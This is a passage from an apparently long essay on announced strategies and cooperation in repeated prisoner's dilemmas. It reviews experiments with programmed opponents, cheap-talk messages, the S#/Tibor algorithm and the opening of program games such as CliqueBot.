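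The same design could test announcements by giving some followers a true description of the pattern at the start. For a Q-learner, this could mean setting its initial value estimates to those the pattern implies. Other followers would start with a false description, to measure how many rounds they need to unlearn it.

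## Experiments with people facing a programmed opponent

The Q-learners could discover a leader's rule only by playing against it. With people, an experimenter can explain the rule before the first round and check that they understand it. If people fail to cooperate mainly because of strategic uncertainty, those who know the rule should cooperate from the start whenever cooperation is the best reply.

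### When people have to work out the rule

Roth and Murnighan ran the first experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an uncertain end, and they kept the opponent's rule secret. According to Duffy and colleagues, subjects in 1978 heard that they faced a programmed opponent, while subjects in 1983 heard that they would play a different person in each of three sessions. In both cases the opponent was really an experimenter, who played tit-for-tat in 1978 and either tit-for-tat or grim trigger in 1983. Using a fixed strategy ensured that differences between subjects didn't come from differences between the people they played. It also put each subject in the position of a follower who has to learn the rule from the opponent's moves.

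People can learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat. *Altruism and selfishness* (Rachlin, 2002) cites several experiments in which tit-for-tat was highly effective at producing cooperation, including some in which one person played against a computer. People's cooperation deteriorates when the other player moves at random, always cooperates or always defects. Always cooperating and always defecting are even simpler strategies than tit-for-tat, so simplicity alone is not enough, and people need a partner whose moves depend on their own.

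The strength of that dependence also matters. In Rachlin's example, each player gets 5 points for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 6 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone. Defecting always gains you 1 point in the current round, and the other player's cooperation always gains you 4. Suppose the other player copies your last move with probability *p* and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperating instead of defecting then raises the chance that they cooperate in the next round by 2*p* − 1. In a long game, this is worth the lost point if 4(2*p* − 1) > 1, or *p* > 0.625.

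A player who knew *p* and cared only about points would switch from always defecting to always cooperating at that value. Baker and Rachlin found in 2001 that people were more likely to cooperate when the other player was more likely to reciprocate. This is the right direction, but a player learning from the moves would struggle to find the threshold. Over 100 rounds, a partner who reciprocates 60% of the time matches 60 moves, give or take five, and one who reciprocates 70% matches about 70.

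The timing of the rounds can change behaviour even when the rule stays the same. Rachlin describes an experiment by Brown in which people playing against tit-for-tat cooperated more when the rounds came in groups of four than when they were evenly spaced. Within a group, each cooperative move made the next one more likely. Rachlin argues that people find it easier to continue a pattern than to make each choice separately. Grouping might also make it easier for people to connect a move with the response to it, and the result is consistent with both explanations.

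Some people notice that their partner is reciprocating and others don't. *Neural correlate of human reciprocity in social interactions* compared these two groups in sessions where the partner was either a human or a computer and played either tit-for-tat or at random. These are the results for a human partner playing tit-for-tat:

| | Noticed the reciprocity | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the participant cooperated | 86.8% | 48.5% |
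| Rounds of mutual cooperation | 80.6% | 34.3% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 6.0% | 36.4% |

The experimenters didn't decide who would notice that tit-for-tat reciprocates, so noticing may not have caused people to cooperate. Cooperating may instead have helped them notice, because someone who nearly always defects against tit-for-tat sees it nearly always defect, and so gets few chances to discover that it reciprocates. With a computer partner, cooperation didn't differ significantly between those who noticed and those who didn't.

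### Telling people the rule

Duffy and colleagues had 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, play 24 repeated games against a computer that played grim trigger. They told the students the computer's strategy, so the students didn't have to work it out during play. The students read an explanation of the rule and had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before they could start. In each round, the screen showed the continuation probability and the move the computer was about to make.

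The payoffs were the 120, 75, 30 and 15 points used earlier, which make cooperation the best reply to grim trigger if *w* is above 0.5. Each student played four games at each of six values of *w*: 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7. They would therefore have done best to cooperate throughout the eight games at 0.67 and 0.7 and defect throughout the other 16. The experimenters paid them a cent a point for six games, one drawn at random for each value of *w*.

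Duffy and colleagues chose grim trigger over tit-for-tat because it makes mistakes easier to identify. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates after defecting may be sensibly trying to restore cooperation. Against grim trigger, cooperation can't be restored, so the player only loses points by trying.

The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round at the lowest and highest values of *w*. The last two columns are estimates for people playing each other, which Duffy and colleagues calculated from a statistical model in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey of such experiments.

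| *w* | Best reply to grim trigger | Students told the rule | Inexperienced people playing people | People playing people, after 25 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Defect | 9.5% | 45.5% | 16.1% |
| 0.7 | Cooperate | 76% | 56% | 62.7% |

The students who knew the rule responded far more strongly to the continuation probability than inexperienced people are estimated to when playing each other. But they weren't more cooperative overall. In the 2021 version of their paper, Duffy and colleagues report that the students cooperated in 48% of first rounds, within the range estimated for inexperienced human pairs. The two groups differ most at *w* = 0.1, where a player who knows the rule has a clear reason to defect.

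Experience narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Between the lowest and highest values of *w*, cooperation is estimated to rise by about 47 percentage points among people who have played 25 games against other people, compared with about 67 among the students who knew the rule. The students gained experience too, and their figures average over all 24 games, so neither of the human columns is an exact match. (For a given *w*, their behaviour changed little after the second game.)

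Duffy and colleagues also recruited 149 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. This older and more varied group responded less to changes in *w*. In the first round, 25.5% cooperated at *w* = 0.1 and 73.8% at *w* = 0.7.

Both groups had the most trouble near the threshold. At *w* = 0.4, over half of each group began by cooperating, although cooperating earns 125 points on average and defecting earns 140.

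### Mistakes by people who knew the rule

On average, the 100 students made the best choice in about 65% of their 48 decisions, and only two played almost perfectly. If people's only difficulty were a lack of information about the opponent, all the students should have played that well.

The clearest mistake was to cooperate after already defecting in the same game, which earned 15 points instead of 30. 52 students did this at least once, and 24 did it in at least three of the 13 games that lasted more than one round. A few may have been checking that the computer followed its rule, and others may have pressed the wrong button, but neither explains well why some students did it repeatedly when they could see the computer's next move. The mistake became less common with practice but didn't disappear.

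A second mistake became more common. Many students cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently because they thought the game was about to end. Only 22% never did this. The chance of the game ending was the same in every round, so a long run of cooperation gave no reason to expect the end. At *w* = 0.7, a student who has cooperated so far can, in any round, expect 250 points by continuing to cooperate and 190 by defecting from then on.

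In the 2026 version of the paper, Duffy and colleagues added an in-person experiment with 101 other students and longer games. They raised the higher continuation probabilities to between 0.67 and 0.85 and ran the four games at each value one after another, to make learning easier. First-round cooperation rose from 15.4% at *w* = 0.1 to 77.7% at *w* = 0.85. About 60% of these students cooperated at least once after defecting.

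One student's results show how hard it can be to learn from experience in these games. In a game with *w* = 0.85, the student cooperated for five rounds and defected in the sixth, which happened to be the last. The gamble gained 45 points. Two games later, the student made the same moves in another game with the same *w*, but this one lasted 15 rounds. The student finished with 765 points, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 1,125.

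Another student cooperated twice in that 15-round game and then defected. The computer defected in all 12 remaining rounds, but the student still cooperated in five of them. The student was playing as though the computer could return to cooperating, as tit-for-tat would have done in the round after each of those five moves.

In these longer games, the students could also have done well without much thought by cooperating in every round. That would have been the best choice in 88 of their 99 decisions and earned 7,425 points, compared with 7,650 for perfect play. But on average they made the best choice only 57 times.

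Duffy and colleagues attribute the errors to inattention. In their model, a person roughly estimates how beneficial cooperation is in the game and combines this estimate with a habit from outside the laboratory. The rougher the estimate, the more the person relies on the habit. To test this, they used a cognitive reflection test, seven questions for which the answer that comes to mind quickly is often wrong. In both original groups, people with higher scores earned more points and cooperated less often after defecting. Among people with lower scores, those who described themselves as patient tended to cooperate more, which fits the idea of a habit, although the link was weak in the online group.

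The high scorers were the ones who cooperated less as a game went on, which suggests that they were trying to guess the last round. I suspect this is a bigger problem for grim trigger than the errors of less attentive players, because one wrong guess ends cooperation for good.

Most of these students defected at least once in the middle of a cooperative game, although they knew exactly what would follow. In theory, grim trigger is better to announce than tit-for-tat because it gives a partner a reason to cooperate at lower values of *w*, as long as nobody defects by accident. With partners like these students, however, a rule that lets them recover from a mistake, such as tit-for-tat, may well produce more cooperation, even if its threat is milder. This could be tested by announcing tit-for-tat to a comparable group.

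### Why the comparison doesn't isolate disclosure

Unlike people in ordinary experiments, Duffy and colleagues' students knew both their opponent's rule and that they were playing a machine. Many people cooperate with another person partly out of concern for them, or because they expect such concern in return, but a student who defects against a computer hurts nobody. This could explain much of the difference at *w* = 0.1, where about 45% of inexperienced people are estimated to cooperate with another person.

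The students could also see the computer's current move. In the first round the screen always showed that the computer would cooperate, so even without knowing the rule, they could have cooperated with no risk of being the only one to do so. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the move from the effect of knowing the rule.

For a player who would otherwise think grim trigger and always defect equally likely, knowing the rule lowers the continuation probability needed for cooperation from 0.571 to 0.5. None of the six probabilities in the original experiment lies between these values, so knowing the rule shouldn't have changed such a player's decision in any of the 24 games. The higher cooperation at *w* = 0.7 must therefore come from people who would otherwise have been much more pessimistic, from people who find the game easier to think about when they know the rule,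 or from the other differences between the experiments.

A cleaner experiment would have all participants knowingly play against the same program, but tell only a randomly chosen half what its rule is. No participant would see the program's next move in advance.

According to Duffy and colleagues, Andreoni and Miller (1993) had people play prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length and told them the probability that their opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat rather than another person. Cooperation increased with this probability. Knowing that some opponents play tit-for-tat gives people a reason to cooperate in the early rounds, and even a selfish person may then want to pass for a tit-for-tat player. This supports Axelrod's condition that a partner must have tit-for-tat in mind. But a higher probability also meant that more people faced tit-for-tat, so the announcement may not account for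 all of the extra cooperation.

### The same rule from a computer and from a person

Baker and Rachlin came closer to varying disclosure directly. In the experiment Rachlin describes, four groups of students at Stony Brook each played 100 rounds against a computer. The computer used a modified tit-for-tat against two groups and a modified Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, against the other two. For each strategy, one group saw a spinner on the screen and learned that it determined the computer's moves, while the other group believed they were playing another person.

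In their unmodified forms, the two rules are equally short. Each needs two states, and they differ only after the computer itself has defected:

| Computer's last move | Player's last move | Tit-for-tat's next move | Pavlov's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperated | Defected | Defect | Defect |
| Defected | Cooperated | Cooperate | Defect |
| Defected | Defected | Defect | Cooperate |

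To restore cooperation, a player must cooperate once with tit-for-tat but defect once against Pavlov, since continuing to cooperate with Pavlov won't restore it. Rachlin calls tit-for-tat a teaching strategy, because it rewards and punishes the player, and Pavlov a learning strategy, because it changes its own behaviour when the player punishes it.

In the last 15 rounds, students who knew that they faced a computer cooperated more with tit-for-tat than with Pavlov. Students who thought that they faced a person cooperated more with Pavlov, even though the incentive to cooperate is stronger with tit-for-tat. With the payoffs in Rachlin's example, steady cooperation earns 5 points a round against either strategy, while always defecting averages 2 in the long run against tit-for-tat and 4 against Pavlov.

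Rachlin's explanation is that people expect other people, but not machines, to respond to reward and punishment. They cooperated more when the opponent behaved as they expected. If this is right, the number of states in a rule is a poor predictor of how easily someone will learn to cooperate with it, because a two-state rule that fits one person's expectations can confuse someone with different ones.

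The experiment doesn't show the effect of disclosing a rule, because the students who learned about the spinner also learned that they were playing a machine. It also compares cooperation only at the end, so it can't show which group learned to cooperate sooner.

Telling people that they face a machine can make them less cooperative. Researchers have had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a bot or a human after telling them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. People started with a bias against bots, and seeing the bots cooperate didn't remove it.

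If a program announces "I am a machine, and I play tit-for-tat", the two parts of the message may have opposite effects. Knowing that the program plays tit-for-tat gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate, but knowing that it is a machine may make the partner less willing to do so, even though this doesn't help them predict how the program will respond.

### Understanding the terms and refusing them

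Researchers can also use programs to distinguish people who don't understand a rule from people who refuse its terms. McAvoy and colleagues made predictions about people playing against extortionate programs, which take the larger share of the gains from cooperation, and generous programs, which take the larger share of the loss when cooperation is incomplete. In the strong version of each, a person who cooperates more gains a third of a cent for every cent the program gains.

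With Axelrod's payoffs, the long-run averages for such programs are:

| Program | Person always cooperates (person, program) | Person always defects (person, program) |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 1.91, 3.73 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Generous | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.23, 0.69 |

People who care only about their own money should always cooperate with both programs. People who mainly want equal payoffs should always cooperate with the generous program and always defect against the extortionate one.

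Someone who defects against the extortionate program may therefore understand it perfectly. In the table, defecting lowers the person's score by 0.91 points a round and the program's by 2.73. An experimenter who counted only cooperative moves might conclude that the program's rule was hard to learn, when the person had learned it but disliked the split.

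## Experiments in which players state their intentions

In the experiments with programmed opponents, people who knew the rule had heard it from an experimenter, whom they had little reason to doubt. Usually the other player makes such a statement, and may gain by lying. In theory, players should therefore give little weight to a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. People often trust such promises anyway, and experiments can measure how much this helps them.

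### Announcing a move, then making it

In the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to wind down the arms race. One side says publicly that it wants to reduce tension. It then announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out as announced, and invites the other side to do something similar. It continues for a while even if the other side doesn't reciprocate, but retaliates in a limited way if the other side tries to take advantage.

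A player using GRIT mostly announces single moves rather than a whole strategy such as tit-for-tat, so the other player can check each announcement almost at once. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the speaker always keeps its word, and that any other speaker would keep a given promise half the time. One kept promise raises the 20% to 33%, a second to 50% and a third to 67%, while a broken promise at any point reduces it to zero.

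Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested GRIT in a prisoner's dilemma of 30 rounds. Thirty-two individuals and 32 groups each played against one of four programs, which the experimenters presented as a single person:

- The GRIT program made a general statement of its intentions, announced specific moves, and retaliated to some extent when the other side exploited it.
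- A competitive program also made announcements, but used them to deceive.
- A third program played tit-for-tat in silence.
- A control program cooperated half of the time.

Both individuals and groups cooperated more with the GRIT program than with any of the others. In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated every time without announcing it, and by the end the difference had disappeared. Because the programs were identical by then, the experiment can't show whether silent tit-for-tat would have caught up on its own, but the result is consistent with announcements bringing cooperation sooner without raising its final level.

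It is also hard to tell which part of GRIT mattered. The deceitful program made announcements too and did worse, which suggests that the announcements have to match the moves. But a program that falsely announces cooperation also defects more, which could explain the difference. Similarly, GRIT made announcements and tit-for-tat didn't, but GRIT may also have retaliated less, and people may have been responding to its milder moves. No program made only the general statement or only the specific announcements, so the experiment can't separate their effects either.

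Honest promises probably work better if the player also retaliates when exploited. In a related experiment, subjects and a programmed opponent first exchanged penalties, and the opponent then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Subjects cooperated more at first if the opponent had answered their penalties with equal ones, but the effect wore off. The experimenters attributed this to the program never retaliating when subjects exploited its promised cooperation. A player who keeps promising to cooperate, and does so whatever happens, is in effect announcing the strategy "always cooperate".

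### Explaining a defection

Players can also use messages to explain moves that went wrong. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) had 312 people at the University of Nottingham play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games averaged eight rounds. Each intended move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. Players saw their partner's actual move, but not the intended one.

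In half of the sessions, players also had to send one of two messages with every move, "I chose A" or "I chose B", where A meant cooperation. The partner saw the message and the move together, after choosing their own move, so the message couldn't prevent a player from being the only one to cooperate in that round, but it could identify a defection as an accident. When both players tried to cooperate, an accident changed at least one of their moves in 23% of rounds, so an eight-round game had about a 12% chance of passing without one.

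A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 4 points in the sessions with high returns and 3 in those with low returns. This difference changes whether cooperation is worthwhile. The next table gives the expected points per game, allowing for accidents, against a partner who plays grim trigger and ignores messages.

| | Play grim trigger too | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| High returns | 6.5 | 5.3 |
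| Low returns | 3.3 | 3.5 |

When returns are high, cooperating is the better reply to grim trigger. If the other player might instead always defect, cooperating is better only if grim trigger is at least 57% likely. When returns are low, cooperating is not worthwhile even against a player known to use grim trigger, because accidents set it off too often.

If all messages were true, cooperating would earn more than defecting in both cases. A player using grim trigger could then ignore accidental defections and punish only intended ones. With low returns, cooperating with such a partner would be worth 7 points a game, and always defecting would be worth 3.25. But a player who defected in every round and lied about it would get 19 points against a partner who believed every message.

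Arechar and colleagues measured how often people intended to cooperate:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| High returns, first round | 47% | 60% |
| High returns, all rounds | 33% | 44% |
| Low returns, first round | 39% | 28% |
| Low returns, all rounds | 25% | 21% |

Messages clearly helped when returns were high. The evidence that they did harm when returns were low is much weaker, because the fall in the first round was only marginally significant and the fall over all rounds could easily be due to chance.

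The first-round increase occurred before players had received any message from their new partner. They seem to have been more willing to take the initial risk because they expected to be able to explain themselves later, or because messages had helped in earlier games.

### Were the messages true?

Players' messages were mostly honest, matching the intended move 78% of the time with high returns and 68% with low returns. Nearly all the lies came from people who defected and claimed to have chosen cooperation. In both settings, 60% or 61% of defectors admitted defecting. Messages were more honest with high returns mainly because more people cooperated and so had no defection to hide.

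More than nine in ten participants lied at least once, but over half lied in no more than 30% of their messages. People were least honest the first time they defected in a game, when their partner might still believe them. They were more often honest about later defections, perhaps because they disliked lying or wanted their partner to recognise the defection as a punishment.

A player's claim to have meant to cooperate was weak evidence that any single defection was an accident. Only 24% of defections with this claim were real accidents when returns were high, and only 8% when returns were low. People still gave the claim some weight, at least the first time. The table shows how often they intended to cooperate after different histories.

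| Partner's last two moves | High returns | Low returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected and claimed to have chosen cooperation | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 29% | 14% |
| Defected twice, claiming both times to have chosen cooperation | 16% | 7% |

In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, Arechar and colleagues compared the earnings of people who always opened with cooperation and people who always opened with defection. When returns were high, the cooperators earned less than the defectors without messages (0.70 points a round against 0.80) but more with messages (0.99 against 0.86). Liars exploited some of the people who always opened by cooperating and saying so, but these people gained more from this leniency because it kept them on good terms with partners who had defected by accident.

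With low returns, the most profitable approach was to defect every time and claim to have cooperated. It earned 0.39 points a round, while defecting and admitting it earned 0.25.

Messages that nobody can verify also give a listener more to learn, because a player who hears an excuse has to remember whether the partner has used it before. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) ran similar noisy games in which players saw their partner's true intentions. These players cooperated about as much as people in games without noise, and most responded only to the intentions. They also used simpler strategies with less memory than people who couldn't see intentions. Arechar and colleagues found only part of this benefit from cheap talk, and only where cooperation could already survive without it.

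### From single moves to plans

A player who says only "I chose A" doesn't reveal what they will do if their partner defects. To announce a strategy, players need a richer language, and its form affects the results. Arechar and colleagues cite an experiment on contributions to a common fund in which talking in a chat room worked almost as well as talking face to face, while exchanging numbers by computer had no effect.

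The economists Cooper and Kühn found that giving people more rounds of communication didn't raise cooperation if they could choose only from a limited menu of messages. They conclude that such menus are a poor substitute for free chat. An experiment that uses one may therefore underestimate how much announcements can raise cooperation.

It also matters whether players dislike lying. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation Under the Shadow of the Future* compares players who move at the same time with players who move in turn and players who can talk. It predicts that players who can talk will coordinate on cooperation the most, because it assumes that many people dislike lying and that enough of what they say is therefore true. An algorithm has no aversion to lying unless its designers link what it says to what it plans to do.

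Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built an algorithm with this link and tested it with people. The algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), adds speech to an earlier one called S++.

### How S++ picks a strategy

Before the first round, S++ uses the rules of the game to compute a set of strategies, called experts. During play, it learns which of them to follow.

The version of S++ that played against people had 13 experts. Ten are based on five possible bargains between the players. In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, one bargain is steady mutual cooperation, at 3 points each. Another alternates between mutual cooperation and exploiting the partner, which gives S++ an average of 4 points and the partner 1.5, the same division that Axelrod's bully imposes. For each bargain, one expert plays its part, and a second also punishes a partner who breaks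 the bargain until the partner has lost whatever it gained by doing so. The other three experts include one that looks for the best reply to the partner's behaviour.

(S++ considers bargains that alternate between two outcomes but leaves out longer cycles, because partners would find them hard to work out. Its designers thus built in a small preference for simplicity.)

S++ chooses between the experts by means of an aspiration level, the average payoff that it currently treats as achievable. The procedure runs as follows:

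1. Estimate the highest payoff that each expert could bring, and set aside those that fall short of the aspiration level.
2. Pick one of the remaining experts and follow it for a few rounds.
3. Move the aspiration level part of the way towards the average payoff from those rounds, update the experts, and start again.

Suppose the aspiration level starts at 4 points and moves a tenth of the way toward the actual payoff after each period. At first, mutual cooperation pays less than the aspiration level, so S++ tries to get the larger share. If the partner resists and both end up with 1 point a round, the level falls over four periods to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97, at which point mutual cooperation is acceptable. Once the payoffs meet the aspiration level, S++ tends to keep its current behaviour.

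Crandall and colleagues observed much the same sequence in games of chicken. Two copies of S++ first tried to bully each other, then began to cooperate fairly. Against a partner that always bullies, S++ learned to give way.

### Tit-for-tat in other games

Before testing S++ with people, Crandall and colleagues compared it with 24 other algorithms in two-player games in which each player chooses between two moves. There are 144 such games if we distinguish them only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. The researchers had the algorithms play each other for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds and ranked them on six measures, including average payoff, worst result and survival in evolving populations.

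| Algorithm | Rank by average payoff, 100 rounds | Rank by average payoff, 50,000 rounds | Mean rank on all measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3 | 1 | 4.8 |
| S++ with less sophisticated experts | 5 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Evolved strategy that remembers one round | 6 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat | 11 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | 24 | 17.6 |
| Random moves | 24 | 25 | 24.4 |

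Generalised tit-for-tat is a version of Littman and Stone's Godfather. It did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in the other games. It fell further behind as games grew longer, because it doesn't adapt to its partner. In Littman and Stone's game of chicken, for instance, Godfather would punish Bully forever, leaving both with 1 point a round, although Godfather could get 1.5 by giving in.

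Bully is even simpler than tit-for-tat, and in the longest games it tied with S++ for the highest average payoff. But it ranked 20th out of 25 on its worst results in those games, as one would expect of a strategy that relies on the other player giving way.

These rankings measure what each algorithm earned, so they are only indirect evidence of how easily its partners learned to cooperate with it. They are evidence against the idea that simple strategies do well in general. Tit-for-tat's fixed rule suits the prisoner's dilemma, but a player who doesn't know which game it will face needs a more flexible strategy.

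### How S# puts a plan into words

S++ was less successful with people. In a first study with four games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and a human partner reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ had to be able to communicate with people to cooperate with them.

Most learning algorithms have nothing to say that a person could follow, because their strategies consist of long lists of numbers. Each of S++'s experts, by contrast, stands for an idea that is easy to put into words, such as "we take turns" or "cooperate or I'll punish you". S# therefore gives each expert a small automaton that produces phrases. For an expert that offers a bargain and punishes departures from it, the automaton works roughly like this:

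| What happens | What S# says |
|---|---|
| The expert takes over | States the plan and threatens punishment if the partner departs from it |
| The partner follows the plan | Praises the partner |
| The partner departs from the plan | Complains |
| The partner has gained by departing | Says that it will punish the partner |
| The punishment is under way | Expresses pleasure at the partner's losses |
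| The punishment is over | Forgives the partner and returns to the plan |

Unlike someone facing a silent grim trigger, the partner hears about the punishment before triggering it. They also learn that it will end.

S# also responds to its partner's proposals. If the partner proposes a plan that could meet the aspiration level, S# considers only the experts that fit the plan. A partner could exploit this by repeatedly proposing mutual cooperation and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't follow their own. It also stops sending messages if its partner keeps ignoring its proposals.

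The phrases come from a fixed list, whereas a language model can write any message. A 2017 preprint of the paper gives the number as 19. Human players had to choose from the same list, and each player sent their messages before seeing the other's.

### What happened when people and S# could talk

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which 220 people played 472 games. In the last, 66 volunteers played chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players do best by taking turns. The computer interface hid whether the partner was a person or S#.

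Pairs of people and pairs of a person and S# did not cooperate very often without messages, but both cooperated twice as much with them. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either kind of pair. Without messages, they cooperated about as often as people who could send messages, and with messages they cooperated far more consistently.

Crandall and colleagues counted the rounds before both players first cooperated two rounds in a row, and found that talking helped both people and S# get there sooner. Reaching this point doesn't guarantee that the players have understood each other, since two players who chose by tossing coins would reach it after 20 rounds on average. So Crandall and colleagues also looked at which pairs cooperated afterwards. S# usually kept cooperating, while many people defected after cooperation had begun, which nearly always lost them points.

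People also broke some of their promises. S# seldom did, because it derives its promises from what it already plans to do. Crandall and colleagues estimated that if the human players had kept their promises and continued to cooperate once cooperation was established, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S#.

This calculation uses recorded games and holds everything else the players did constant. In a real experiment, people who saw their partner keep every promise might trust that partner more, or try to exploit them. Still, the calculation suggests that people who could talk to each other lost cooperation largely through broken promises and unnecessary defections. This is consistent with the finding that many students defected against a grim trigger they fully understood.

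### Is this a simple strategy that announces itself?

S# as a whole is complex. It has 13 experts, a changing aspiration level, an automaton of phrases for each expert, and rules for when to speak and listen. Some of this complexity improves performance, since in the comparison of algorithms, S++ dropped from a mean rank of 1.2 to 6.1 when it used less sophisticated experts.

But the partner doesn't have to understand all that. At any moment, S# follows one fairly simple expert and describes that expert's plan in a sentence or two. The description is honest, but it doesn't reveal when S# might switch to another plan. A partner who hears that S# is demanding the larger share, for example, doesn't learn that S# will accept an equal share if the partner holds out for a few rounds.

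The messages include threats, hostile remarks and praise as well as plans. Threats and praise may affect people in ways unrelated to learning a rule, and the final study switched all the messages on or off together, so it can't show how much each kind contributed. S# sent more threats and hostile remarks than human players did, and less praise. Even so, people rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of communication, and often couldn't tell which they were playing.

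An earlier version called S#- talks but ignores what its partner says, which helps to separate the effect of speaking from that of listening. People played it in the Block Game, in which two players take turns choosing from nine blocks until each has three, and a valid set earns points. The best fair arrangement is for the players to alternate who gets the most valuable set each round. S#- earned substantially more with human partners when it could talk, so an algorithm can benefit from announcing its plans even if it ignores the answers. Listening probably helps too, because when copies of the algorithm played each other, both speaking and responding helped them cooperate.

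### When the algorithm is silent

*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) examined why S# needs to talk to cooperate with people but often doesn't need to with a copy of itself. The experiments used the Block Dilemma, a similar game played for money over 15 rounds, though players didn't know the number of rounds in advance. Players can settle for safe sets of equal value or earn more by taking turns with the best set, the squares. Taking turns is riskier because whoever gives up the squares first has to trust the other player to give them up in the next round.

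Ten pairs of people who couldn't communicate never managed to take turns in this way. Most settled for the safe sets, and players earned an average of 67 cents a round. Of ten other pairs who could talk freely, four took turns with the squares throughout, and players averaged $1.08 a round.

In one of the talking pairs, the players agreed that taking turns would be best, but the one who moved first then took the squares three times running, thinking he could get away with it. His partner wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation would be a good idea, and in the next round blocked him, so both lost money. From then on they took turns. Talking had made the plan clear quite early, but it took a threat and actual retaliation to make both players follow it.

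Pairs of S# often learned to take turns even without exchanging messages. They were a little slower than people to settle into a pattern, and one copy exploited the other more often, but they hardly ever chose the safe sets. S# starts with a high aspiration level, so it doesn't consider those sets until better plans have failed. Two copies also look for the same kind of arrangement, so each is likely to recognise what the other is offering. This resembles Axelrod's condition that a partner must have tit-for-tat in mind.

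A silent S# and a person lack this common starting point. Whiting and colleagues had 45 people play against S# in the form of a robot called Tibor, which had an expressive face and could move the blocks. When Tibor gave no signals, the two sides cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds and often blocked each other. The silent Tibor could still hear the person's proposals and take them into account, whereas S#- speaks but doesn't listen. Together, the results suggest that with people it matters more that the algorithm speaks than that it listens, although no experiment compared the two versions directly.

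People's dislike of machines could also have caused the trouble. To check, Whiting and colleagues had ten more people play, without communication, against a human confederate who secretly chose the blocks that S# dictated. The results were similar to those with the silent robot, with significantly more fighting than between ordinary human pairs. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the strategy was the main cause.

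At some point, 36 of the 45 people either proposed taking turns with the squares to the robot, Tibor, or agreed to do so. Of these, three of the eight whose robot gave no signals ended up taking turns, compared with 23 of the 28 whose robot gave signals of some kind. Two of the five who failed with the silent robot refused to give up the squares when its turn came. A third tried to carry out the plan, but the robot tried to bully them instead.

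Cooperation also more than doubled, compared with no signals, when Whiting and colleagues gave Tibor facial expressions and remarks about its feelings but no statements about strategy. A friendlier robot may simply put people in a more cooperative mood. But Tibor's expressions reflected the internal state of S#, so an angry face after a broken agreement could also show people what the robot was aiming for.

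Statements about strategy raised both players' earnings without making the division more equal:

| | Person's earnings per round | Robot's earnings per round | Robot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statements about strategy | $0.46 | $0.76 | $0.30 |
| Statements about strategy | $0.76 | $1.04 | $0.28 |

Some of Tibor's proposals were very unfair. In 12 of the 22 games in which it could state its plans, it proposed always getting the squares itself, while people made the equivalent demand in only four games. A person playing with a Tibor that stated its plans still earned 32 cents a round less than someone who could talk freely with another person.

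## Games in which players can read each other's strategies

People playing with S# could learn what it would do next only from its messages. If players could read each other's rules before acting, they would not have to trust an announcement or test it with a defection. Game theorists model this as a program game, in which each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses a move.

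Most work on program games uses a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so players cannot punish a defection later. Ordinary players would both defect, but programs can do better because a program can base its move on the other program's text. A player who submits a different program may therefore also change what the opponent does. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by switching to a different program.

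In these games, the program a player reads is the same one that makes the other player's move, so submitting a program both verifiably discloses a strategy and commits the player to it. If players could swap their programs after others had read them, the published code would be little more credible than a non-binding promise.

### A program that recognises its copy

Tennenholtz's best-known example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain why two copies form an equilibrium. With Axelrod's payoffs, each copy earns 3 points. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

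CliqueBot is very simple and completely open, so an opponent can easily see how to make it cooperate. But if one player adds a blank line or renames a variable, the two texts no longer match, even though the change is harmless, so both programs defect and the players get 1 point each. Two players writing separately would almost never produce exactly the same text, so they have to agree on one beforehand. Simplicity then hardly matters, because a thousand-line program is as easy to copy as a three-line one.

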